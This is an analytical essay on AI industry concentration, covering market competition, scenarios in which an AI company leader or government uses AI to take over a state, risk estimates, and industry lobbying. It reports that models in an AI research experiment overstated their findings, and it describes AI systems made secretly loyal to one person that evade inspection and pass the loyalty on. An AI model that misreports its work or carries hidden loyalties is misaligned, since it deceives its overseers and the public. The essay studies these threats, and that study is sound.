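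Distribution may matter more. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine or an Android phone, and Microsoft can add AI to Office, while a start-up has to persuade each of those people to look for its product. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies grew because the internet was open, then built closed systems on top of it, and are now trying to do the same with AI.

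Companies that build products on someone else's model are also vulnerable. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few dominant firms create future applications. Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool and pays a frontier developer for every query. If the tool succeeds, the developer can launch its own version and undercut the start-up, which must keep paying its new competitor.

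Leaving a provider can be expensive because, as Marciniak notes, customers adapt their data, working routines, security checks and staff training to one company's system. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for a model and would have to spend $3 million on testing and retraining to switch. A rival that charges 20% less would save it $2 million a year, so the bank would recover the cost of switching in 18 months. If it expects a different company to be cheapest by then, it may stay. Frequent changes in the leading provider can therefore discourage a single switch, but they also give the bank a reason to build systems that work with several models.

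So far, contracts have done little to keep customers from leaving. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than it earned that quarter. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. If many accept, a rival with a better model will have to wait for those contracts to expire or persuade customers to pay for both services.

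Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers do respond to quality. Its revenue grew 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because people disliked several Claude models and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, since some observers think customers use less AI in the summer, and 47% in three months is still extremely fast growth.

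### Wheeler's argument about a bust

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks a financial crash could strengthen some of the leading AI companies. He warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

According to Fortune (2026), American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending on it reached nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s. Railway companies borrowed heavily to lay track before there was enough traffic to pay for it. When they could no longer borrow, many went bankrupt, but the track remained. After the panic of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many of the bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

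Something similar could happen in AI. A developer might promise to buy compute for years ahead, only for its customers to spend less than it expected or a rival to force down prices. Its revenue would fall, but it would still have to pay for the compute. If investors then refused to give it more money, it would have to sell itself to a company with profits from another business.

Anthropic has commitments of about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would come to $68 billion a year, so if growth stopped now, Anthropic could not pay those bills from sales even if it had no other costs. It could cancel some contracts and draw on its savings for a few years. The shortfall would arise only if revenue stopped growing very suddenly, and there is no sign of that.

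If Anthropic did need a buyer, Amazon and Google would be obvious candidates. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, but Zinner notes that each company can waive its own limit. Anthropic's founders and trustees might resist, and antitrust authorities might block the purchase, but they would find it harder to refuse if the alternative were bankruptcy.

A bust would hurt the dominant firms too. They have spent hundreds of billions on data centres, and some of their biggest customers are the developers that might fail. But they have other income. Microsoft's AI sales to OpenAI are less than a tenth of its total revenue, so it could survive losing them. A developer that lost most of its sales probably couldn't survive on its own.

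Newcomers might also gain from a crash, because unused chips would become cheap to rent. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could be among the useful things left after a bust. But the paper is pessimistic overall, and argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time.

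AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* is more favorable to mergers. It cites evidence that mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing have often coincided with more research, and that other firms often make wider use of a technology after a large company acquires it. This reasonably answers the fear that consolidation would slow AI down, but not the fear about control, since a merged company could do more research and still leave fewer people deciding how to use the results.

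Wheeler's argument seems strongest for independent developers with high fixed costs. It applies much less to Google, which is more likely to be a buyer.

### Evidence that competition persists

No company has yet turned a lead in AI models into lasting dominance. In the autumn of 2026, first place changed hands within weeks, and the top three models were only a few points apart. This most weakens the argument that a company with more users stays ahead by using their data to improve its models. OpenAI had an enormous head start in users after it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but Anthropic overtook it with a much smaller audience, so user data was not decisive. There is less evidence that a newcomer with no users could catch up, because all three leaders have plenty.

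Prices have fallen sharply. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92% between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and October 2024. They compared the market to a textbook price war, in which firms undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of one more sale. They also cited observers who thought the leading developers were barely covering those costs.

That description no longer fits Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. It needs much of the difference to pay for research, so this does not prove that it is overcharging. But a company in an all-out price war could not keep such a margin. Competition is still having some effect, since lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts reduced the increase in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters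 by about $600 million, or about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

Comparing the 14 companies of 2024 with today's three leaders doesn't show that the market has narrowed, because those 14 had beaten a model that was already 19 months old. A fairly large number of companies can probably also beat the best model of early 2025. The theory's prediction about costs has held up better. Korinek and Vipra reported that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that many people expected it to reach a billion within a few years. Anthropic now spends several billion dollars on research computing every six months, although that pays for many experiments and more than one model.

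Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, so they weaken the barrier of fixed costs. A company willing to be a few months behind can avoid most of the development cost, as the copier does in the example. Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge for ordinary work, because customers who don't need the best model have a cheap alternative. Both effects depend on developers continuing to release their weights, which some of the strongest Chinese developers have recently not done.

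Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Vincent and colleagues point out that the ability to use or profit from open models may depend on access to capital. A hospital that replaces Claude with an open-weight model may still rent its compute from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rankings measure model quality, so the changes at the top are also weak evidence about distribution, such as which model comes installed on people's phones.

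Two years is also a short time to judge a theory about how markets settle. Korinek and Vipra thought a leader might eventually use its AI to speed up its own research and increase its lead. If that happened, rivals might have nothing good enough to sell, even if compute were cheap and customers were free to switch.

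## How a technical lead could become power over a state

If a leading developer used its AI to speed up its own research, it might pull so far ahead that its rivals' money, chips and customers no longer mattered much. Some researchers think such a company could escape the control of its own government. To do that, it would have to turn a short lead over competitors into a long one, then use its better technology to gain power over a government that has an army and courts, and critics doubt that it could do either.

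### How a few months could become years

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues for the first step in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Customers can use ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeably. But if AI enormously accelerates AI research, each month will bring much more progress, and a company a few months behind will have far less capable systems than the leader's.

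Suppose company B follows the same path as company A, three months later. At first, B is three months of progress behind. Then A's systems become good enough to make its research ten times faster. When B reaches the same point three months later, A has made another 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gap between their models has grown tenfold, even though B is still following A by three months.

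The gap in capability is the lead multiplied by the speed of research:

| Speed of research | Gap with a three-month lead | Gap with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 1 month |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 2 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| A hundred times as fast | 25 years | about 8 years |

These figures assume that the faster pace lasts. If the easy discoveries instead run out after a month and research returns to its old pace, A's advantage peaks at 12 months of old-pace progress. The gap returns to three months once B has had its own fast month.

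They also assume that A can keep its methods secret, but researchers change jobs, and rivals can learn from a released model's answers. If B learned of every discovery within a month and could use it straight away, it would trail by one month instead of three.

Experiments could also limit the speed-up. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. An AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the pace of research. To make research ten times as fast, it would also have to choose experiments well enough to need only a fifth as many.

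Even a lead of two and a half years would not necessarily give a developer power over anyone. Nobody could use GPT-5 to conquer a country that had GPT-4. The argument depends on which abilities arrive during the fast period, and Cotra is thinking of AI that is far better than people at finding flaws in software, persuading voters or designing weapons. She argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's system were far beyond all the others, the only adequate defence against it might come from that same company.

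Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could train its AI to obey the company rather than the lawful chain of command, then sell it to the army and the police. Or it could keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military.

The second plan looks harder, because weapons need factories and B will reach A's present level in three months. But A might hold its rivals back with attacks on software, which need no factories. Cotra says a lot depends on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. She thinks there is a good chance the leader's advantage would become vast.

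### Evidence on automated AI research

The best direct test so far suggests that AI cannot yet do a researcher's whole job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's improvement, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their write-ups also overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

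The comparison somewhat understates the models' ability. Researchers published the human method because it worked, and the experiment did not count the human ideas that failed. It also covered only one method, and a company's unreleased models may be better. Still, a model that needs a person to check whether its discoveries are real cannot make research ten times faster by itself, because the person's time would limit the pace.

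OpenAI has reported more encouraging results for the same model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, on its own. Post-training is the work developers do after a model's initial training to make it useful. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 16.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on an index of abilities related to self-improvement.

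The two results are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol seems able to run a training process that people already understand, but much less able to invent a better one. Automating the known parts of research would still speed it up, perhaps by two or three times, but Cotra's argument depends on a larger and more lasting speedup.

Some forecasters expect it soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier. All its forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. A forecast that moves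 this much in one update could easily move back, but it is a reason not to treat October's experiment as reassurance for more than a year or so.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the second step more than the first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations, which change much more slowly, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and governing a country is highly open-ended.

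An army might need years to test a new AI system, retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures, which would give the leading company's rivals plenty of time to offer something similar. This is a strong objection to Cotra's first route, in which the company gains power because the state depends on its AI. It is weaker against the second, because a company can use its own systems internally without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

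*AGI and World Government* (2026), a set of working notes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists "Not much" as one possible outcome after someone builds human-level AI. In that outcome, which nothing observed so far rules out, research runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

### Three ways to do without people

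Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen if AI could do the work of such people. The report, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), identifies three risk factors.

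One route is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A president who wants to close a newspaper unlawfully needs police officers to enter the building, lawyers to write the order and officials to process it. Any of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the president, no one in the chain could refuse. The leader would not have to keep this secret, and might present it as a more efficient way to run an organisation.

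Another route to power is a secret loyalty hidden in an AI system. It could give a company leader influence over organisations that would never knowingly accept his orders, whereas an openly loyal workforce helps only someone who already has the authority to install one. A defence ministry might buy an AI system, test it and use it for years, believing that it served the ministry. Officers who would have refused an unlawful order would not hear of it. If AI systems also build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so replacing a model might not remove it.

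The last is exclusive access to AI that is much better than what everyone else has. A few people might use it to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign in great detail. Until now, such projects have needed hundreds of experts, some of whom would probably have had moral objections. Their opponents would also have to defend themselves with inferior tools.

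Davidson and his colleagues were writing about future systems, but a mild form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026, Anthropic developed a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Under a programme called Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to fix their systems before wider release. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a useful precedent for protecting critical organisations. But the post points out that the programme let a few private actors decide who could prepare for a threat on the scale of those that states pose.

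Anthropic used its exclusive access to help defenders, and releasing the model to everyone at once would probably have been worse. The example shows that a company can have a capability that interests governments before most of them have it, and can choose which of them to help. It doesn't show that the company intended to seize anything.

The factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to an advanced system could use it to give other systems a secret loyalty. Once those systems did most of the work in a government, its workforce would seem obedient but would not be obeying the people who thought they were in charge. 80,000 Hours adds that people who gained power this way could use their AI advantage to keep it, so any harm might last a very long time.

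All of this assumes that AI becomes capable and reliable enough to replace soldiers, officials and engineers. Today's models still depend on many people to build, repair and supervise their infrastructure, and those people could stop work. People's ability to check a developer by refusing to work would weaken gradually, starting in offices and data centres, long before robots could replace an army.

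### Kastner's scenario

The most detailed published account of a company leader taking over is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Kastner (2025) wrote. It is fiction with an argument behind it, and Kastner sets out four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can confidently check what goals a system has.
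- One company and one country are well ahead of the rest.
- The company's chief executive wants power and takes the chance when it comes.

The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, starts out as an optimist who wants to cure cancer. His company's AI now does most of its own research, and he expects the government to step in once it understands what is coming. He fears that officials will nationalise the company or misuse its technology, and he also likes being in control. He uses an AI assistant that obeys him without question, and that nobody else monitors, to train the company's next systems to be secretly loyal to him.

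The president creates an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access and becomes one of several people with a say. But the committee comes a few months too late, because the AI systems are already loyal to him and pass that loyalty on to the next generation of systems.

Government officials then help the chief executive by combining the country's compute into one project and running OpenBrain's AI on it, because they want to stay ahead of China. Rival chief executives are suspicious and have their own AI systems inspect OpenBrain's, but their systems are weaker and cannot find what it hides. The army reluctantly adopts the AI as well. Public opinion shifts in the chief executive's favour, partly because his systems influence what people see. The country still has a president and a congress at the end, but the chief executive makes the real decisions.

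A developer with a technical lead in AI could gain power over a state without defeating its army. In an interview with Hadshar, 80,000 Hours raises the similar possibility that a few people could come to control the political decisions that matter by shaping what others believe.

The first two assumptions are in tension, as Kastner acknowledges. If nobody can check an AI system's goals, the chief executive cannot check that it is loyal to him. A system with goals of its own could behave just as a loyal one would until it no longer needed him. He would have to be unreasonably confident of its loyalty to go ahead, and Kastner suggests that this risk might deter some people from trying.

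The scenario also makes the strong assumption that one company has a commanding lead. OpenBrain's lead is three to six months, not much longer than some recent leads, but it is decisive because research in the story moves so fast. Every doubt about Cotra's argument therefore applies to the scenario too. If two companies stayed level, each could inspect the other's systems with equally strong tools.

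OpenAI's founders did not think it far-fetched that a chief executive might want that much power. In an email that the AI Futures Project quotes from court documents, Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against designing OpenAI so that Musk could make himself a dictator. Musk had been worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might do the same.

Suppose developers can give AI the goals they intend, and the other three assumptions are independent and each have a 50% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold would then be one in eight, and the plan could still fail. But the assumptions may not be independent. A chief executive who is willing to deceive his colleagues is more likely to run a company where nobody can check what he does, because he has reasons to prevent such checks.

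Kastner thinks a takeover could be less secretive than this. A chief executive could have his company write vague rules about whom its AI ultimately serves, then exploit the ambiguity. Some employees would notice, but they might be loyal to him or think they had no power to object. This version would take less technical skill and would not require him to deceive the whole company, so it may well be more realistic than the main scenario.

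### Estimates of the danger

The newest estimate for these routes, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in late November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Most of the risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with one of the top AI companies.

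Both figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gives the first condition a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, would multiply both figures by 0.3. That leaves about 7% for control by fewer than 25 people and about 2.4% for company leaders alone.

The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Such a model can help keep a person's beliefs consistent, but it adds no new evidence. The ranges are wide, and another careful author could probably arrive at numbers half or twice as large. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the percentages because it rests on a reason others can examine, which is that a company has to overcome its own government.

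Other researchers have made similar guesses about different events. The AI Futures Project team puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over, and higher if small groups count too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years.

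All these people know one another's work, and Kastner drew heavily on Davidson's report. So their agreement that the danger is well above 1% is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, about 24 risks in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Experts rated severity only for the risks they had expertise in. Power centralisation came fourth, with an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top three risks all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means very little.

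The experts who assessed power centralisation gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes, with 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup, because the definition includes any concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, the collapse of democratic norms or financial losses above $100 billion. An expert who expected a few companies to overcharge everyone could have given a high figure without thinking that anyone would take over a state. The study is good evidence that worry about concentrated power extends well beyond a few forecasters,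 but it is little help in judging the scenarios they describe.

| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century that does what its controllers intend | about 23% |
| nonplus | The same, through company leaders only | As above | about 8% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive becomes dictator | AI itself does not take over | 2% to 20% |
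| The Cognitive Revolution (Davidson) | AI-enabled coups within 30 years | None given | about 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 18% |

### Whether governments can stop a company

The main objection is that states are much stronger than companies. The US government can arrest executives, seize data centres and cut off their electricity. A frontier developer cannot easily hide, because its data centres are enormous and its suppliers know where they are. nonplus gives company leaders only 8%, mainly because their government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

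There is little doubt that governments have the means to intervene today, but they also have to notice in time, and a data centre looks the same from outside however capable the model inside it is. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. If a company can take months to acknowledge something like that, officials could easily learn three months late that its research had become ten times faster.

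Governments also have to want to stop a developer from gaining power over the state. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown in September. Later that month, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen, a strong critic of the commitment, writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

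The government has since taken some steps to learn more. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. These steps would help the government notice problems, but a report does not give it the ability to act within weeks.

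The clearest recent test of strength between an AI developer and the US government was Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). In early 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action while the case continued.

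The dispute partly supports the objection, because a government angry with a leading developer acted against it within days and did not seem afraid of it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately, so the army would still have AI. If Anthropic had been two and a half years ahead of its rivals, cutting it off would have meant giving up the best defence available, which is the dependence that worries Cotra.

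But the government did not stop Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing fast. It had used only some of its powers, and seizing the company would have been very different. Still, its measures fell far short of controlling the company, and a court limited even those. Courts rightly protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but the same protection could slow a government that faced a real emergency and had only secret evidence of it.

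The dispute is also odd evidence that governments protect the public from companies, since the company wanted limits on surveillance and weapons and the government wanted fewer. Many people think elected officials should make such decisions rather than Anthropic. Whether or not they are right, the government wanted more control over AI for itself and was not using its power to disperse that control. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot".

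The objection is also strongest for the country where a company has its staff and data centres. Most governments have no frontier developer to inspect or seize. They could ban an American company's products, but if their hospitals and tax offices relied on those products, a ban would hurt them before it hurt the company. A small state might therefore be unable to resist a company that the US government could stop within a week.

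### When a government and a company combine

If a head of government joined forces with an AI company, each would remove the other's main obstacle. The company's leader has advanced AI but no lawful authority over soldiers, while the head of government has that authority but still needs people to obey. If the company supplied AI that obeyed the head of government even when the orders were unlawful, that leader would need far fewer willing people, and the company would have nothing to fear from the government. Along the way, the government could also give the company compute and protection from competitors in return for favourable treatment.

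The early stages might look like ordinary government business. A president can lawfully buy military AI, keep the details secret and favour one supplier. The legislature and the courts could still object, but they would first have to find out what the systems were trained to do, and the president and the supplier would both have reasons not to tell them.

Such partners would have good reasons to distrust each other. The president could have the chief executive arrested once the systems were in place, and the chief executive could have secretly made the systems loyal to himself. This distrust might prevent some partnerships, but people have often seized power together and fought over it afterwards.

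A state might take over an AI developer rather than partner with one. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a government. The executive branch would then have a great deal of control over what AI systems are trained to value and which models are released. Linch found this fairly concerning too, because it also concentrates power.

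When several companies have equally good AI, it is hard for any one of them to overpower a government, since the government can turn to the others. Competition is less help against a president who wants an AI that will follow unlawful orders, because only one company needs to agree. In February, the Defense Department quickly found another supplier after Anthropic said no.

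## How developers influence the rules that govern them

A developer can entrench itself without overpowering the government if the government writes rules in its favour. Every large AI company tries to influence the law, and several of their leaders have asked for more regulation. It is often hard to tell whether their requests would protect the public or mainly the companies.

### What counts as capture

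Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry steers the rules or the regulator towards its own interests. American air travel is a classic example. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. From 1950 to 1974, it received 79 applications to start a major airline and approved none, which benefited existing airlines much more than passengers.

An industry can also capture its regulator by keeping the rules weak. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) with David Moss, calls this corrosive capture. Critics accuse AI developers of both kinds of capture. They say that OpenAI's president and his allies want rules too weak to matter, and that Anthropic wants rules so demanding that only rich companies could follow them.

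Ordinary lobbying is not capture. A developer that tells a senator a bill would hurt its business is lobbying as farmers and hospitals do, and the senator can also hear from the bill's supporters. Honest expert advice is not capture either, even if the expert's employer gains from it. If a Google engineer points out that models could cheat on a proposed safety test, the regulator should fix the test.

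According to Carpenter, proving regulatory capture requires showing what the public interest was, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Accusers usually have evidence that a company lobbied, but they less often show that the public would have been better off with the alternative rule.

### Campaign money

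Leading the Future, the largest political network in the AI industry, is a group of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

Leading the Future's lead committee started 2026 with $39.3 million, received $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ended March with $51.1 million, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission. During the quarter, it gave $10 million to other political committees but bought no campaign advertising itself. Its affiliates, one for each party, do most of the advertising. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as donors of $12.5 million each, in their own names rather than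 OpenAI's.

The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which adds up the federal filings. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

The filings do not show all of the network's money. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, but the lead committee had disclosed only about $75.5 million by the end of March. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the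 network also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment.

Anthropic also spends money on this fight, but on the side of the rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting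 an opponent of regulation in his place.

It did no better in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. Crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of them. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

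Those losses are good evidence that the industry cannot simply buy a Congress, but it can gain influence without winning seats. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the crypto industry's network. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake spends fairly small amounts supporting candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards loyalty and improves its record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, which should now be weaker. Still, a state legislator considering an AI bill may remember that Bores wrote one and faced $8.2 million of hostile advertising.

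### Lobbying and expertise

*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) puts spending on AI lobbying at an estimated $1.2 billion in 2026 but gives no source. Organisations spend over $4 billion a year on all federal lobbying, so the estimate probably includes the total lobbying spending of companies that mentioned AI among many other subjects.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant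 who says Trump delayed the original order after pushback from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. According to Newsday, Trump said he delayed it because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The order only partly meets Carpenter's standard for capture and is better evidence of influence. Companies pushed for a shorter review and got one. But nobody has shown what government testers could find in 90 days that they would miss in 30, and a longer voluntary review might have led more developers to refuse to take part.

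Officials also rely on developers for knowledge. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It suggests that governments build on emerging industry standards and involve industry experts from the start, while keeping authority over the requirements. This is sensible, because a government that refused to learn from developers would write bad tests. But if it adopts their tests, it also adopts any gaps in them. For example, if no company checks whether its models are secretly loyal to its chief executive, the official tests might not either.

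Some officials come from the industry. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors. A government that wants people who understand the industry will find many of them there. Kupor's background is a reason to let outsiders see what the task force decides, though it does not show that he favours his old firm. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, on the grounds that lawmakers could not properly write rules without it.

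### State laws, compliance costs and media

Companies that cannot stop Congress from regulating them may still want federal rules to replace state ones. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the campaign money from OpenAI's president and investors as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The companies reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict one another. Consumer groups reply that states act faster than Congress and are closer to the people affected. The content of the rules matters more than which level of government sets them. The public would lose little if Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict federal ones, but replacing them with a voluntary scheme would leave developers with no binding rules in their place.

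Strict rules can also help large firms. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost any company that trains a frontier model $30 million a year. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of its revenue on this, while a start-up with $60 million in revenue would spend half of its revenue.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exemptions for small firms. California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because smaller firms are spared those duties, much of the accusation does not hold for that law, but a newcomer may need to grow past the threshold and take them on before it can challenge the leaders.

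Developers can also influence the public discussion that precedes a law. In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show where John Coogan and Jordi Hays interview technology executives and investors. OpenAI said the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political and policy work, oversees the show. Even without orders from him, the hosts could go easier on OpenAI, and its critics could decline invitations.

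TBPN, the talk show OpenAI owns, has a small audience compared with the media other developers own. Elon Musk's company owns X, Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Anyone who objects to OpenAI owning TBPN should object at least as much to a developer controlling what hundreds of millions of people see. TBPN is unusual mainly because its audience includes many of the people who invest in AI, build it and advise governments about it.

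### The executives' plans for regulation

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) finds in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body to set standards, certify that developers meet them and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three want the United States to lead, and they would apply the rules only to the few most powerful models.

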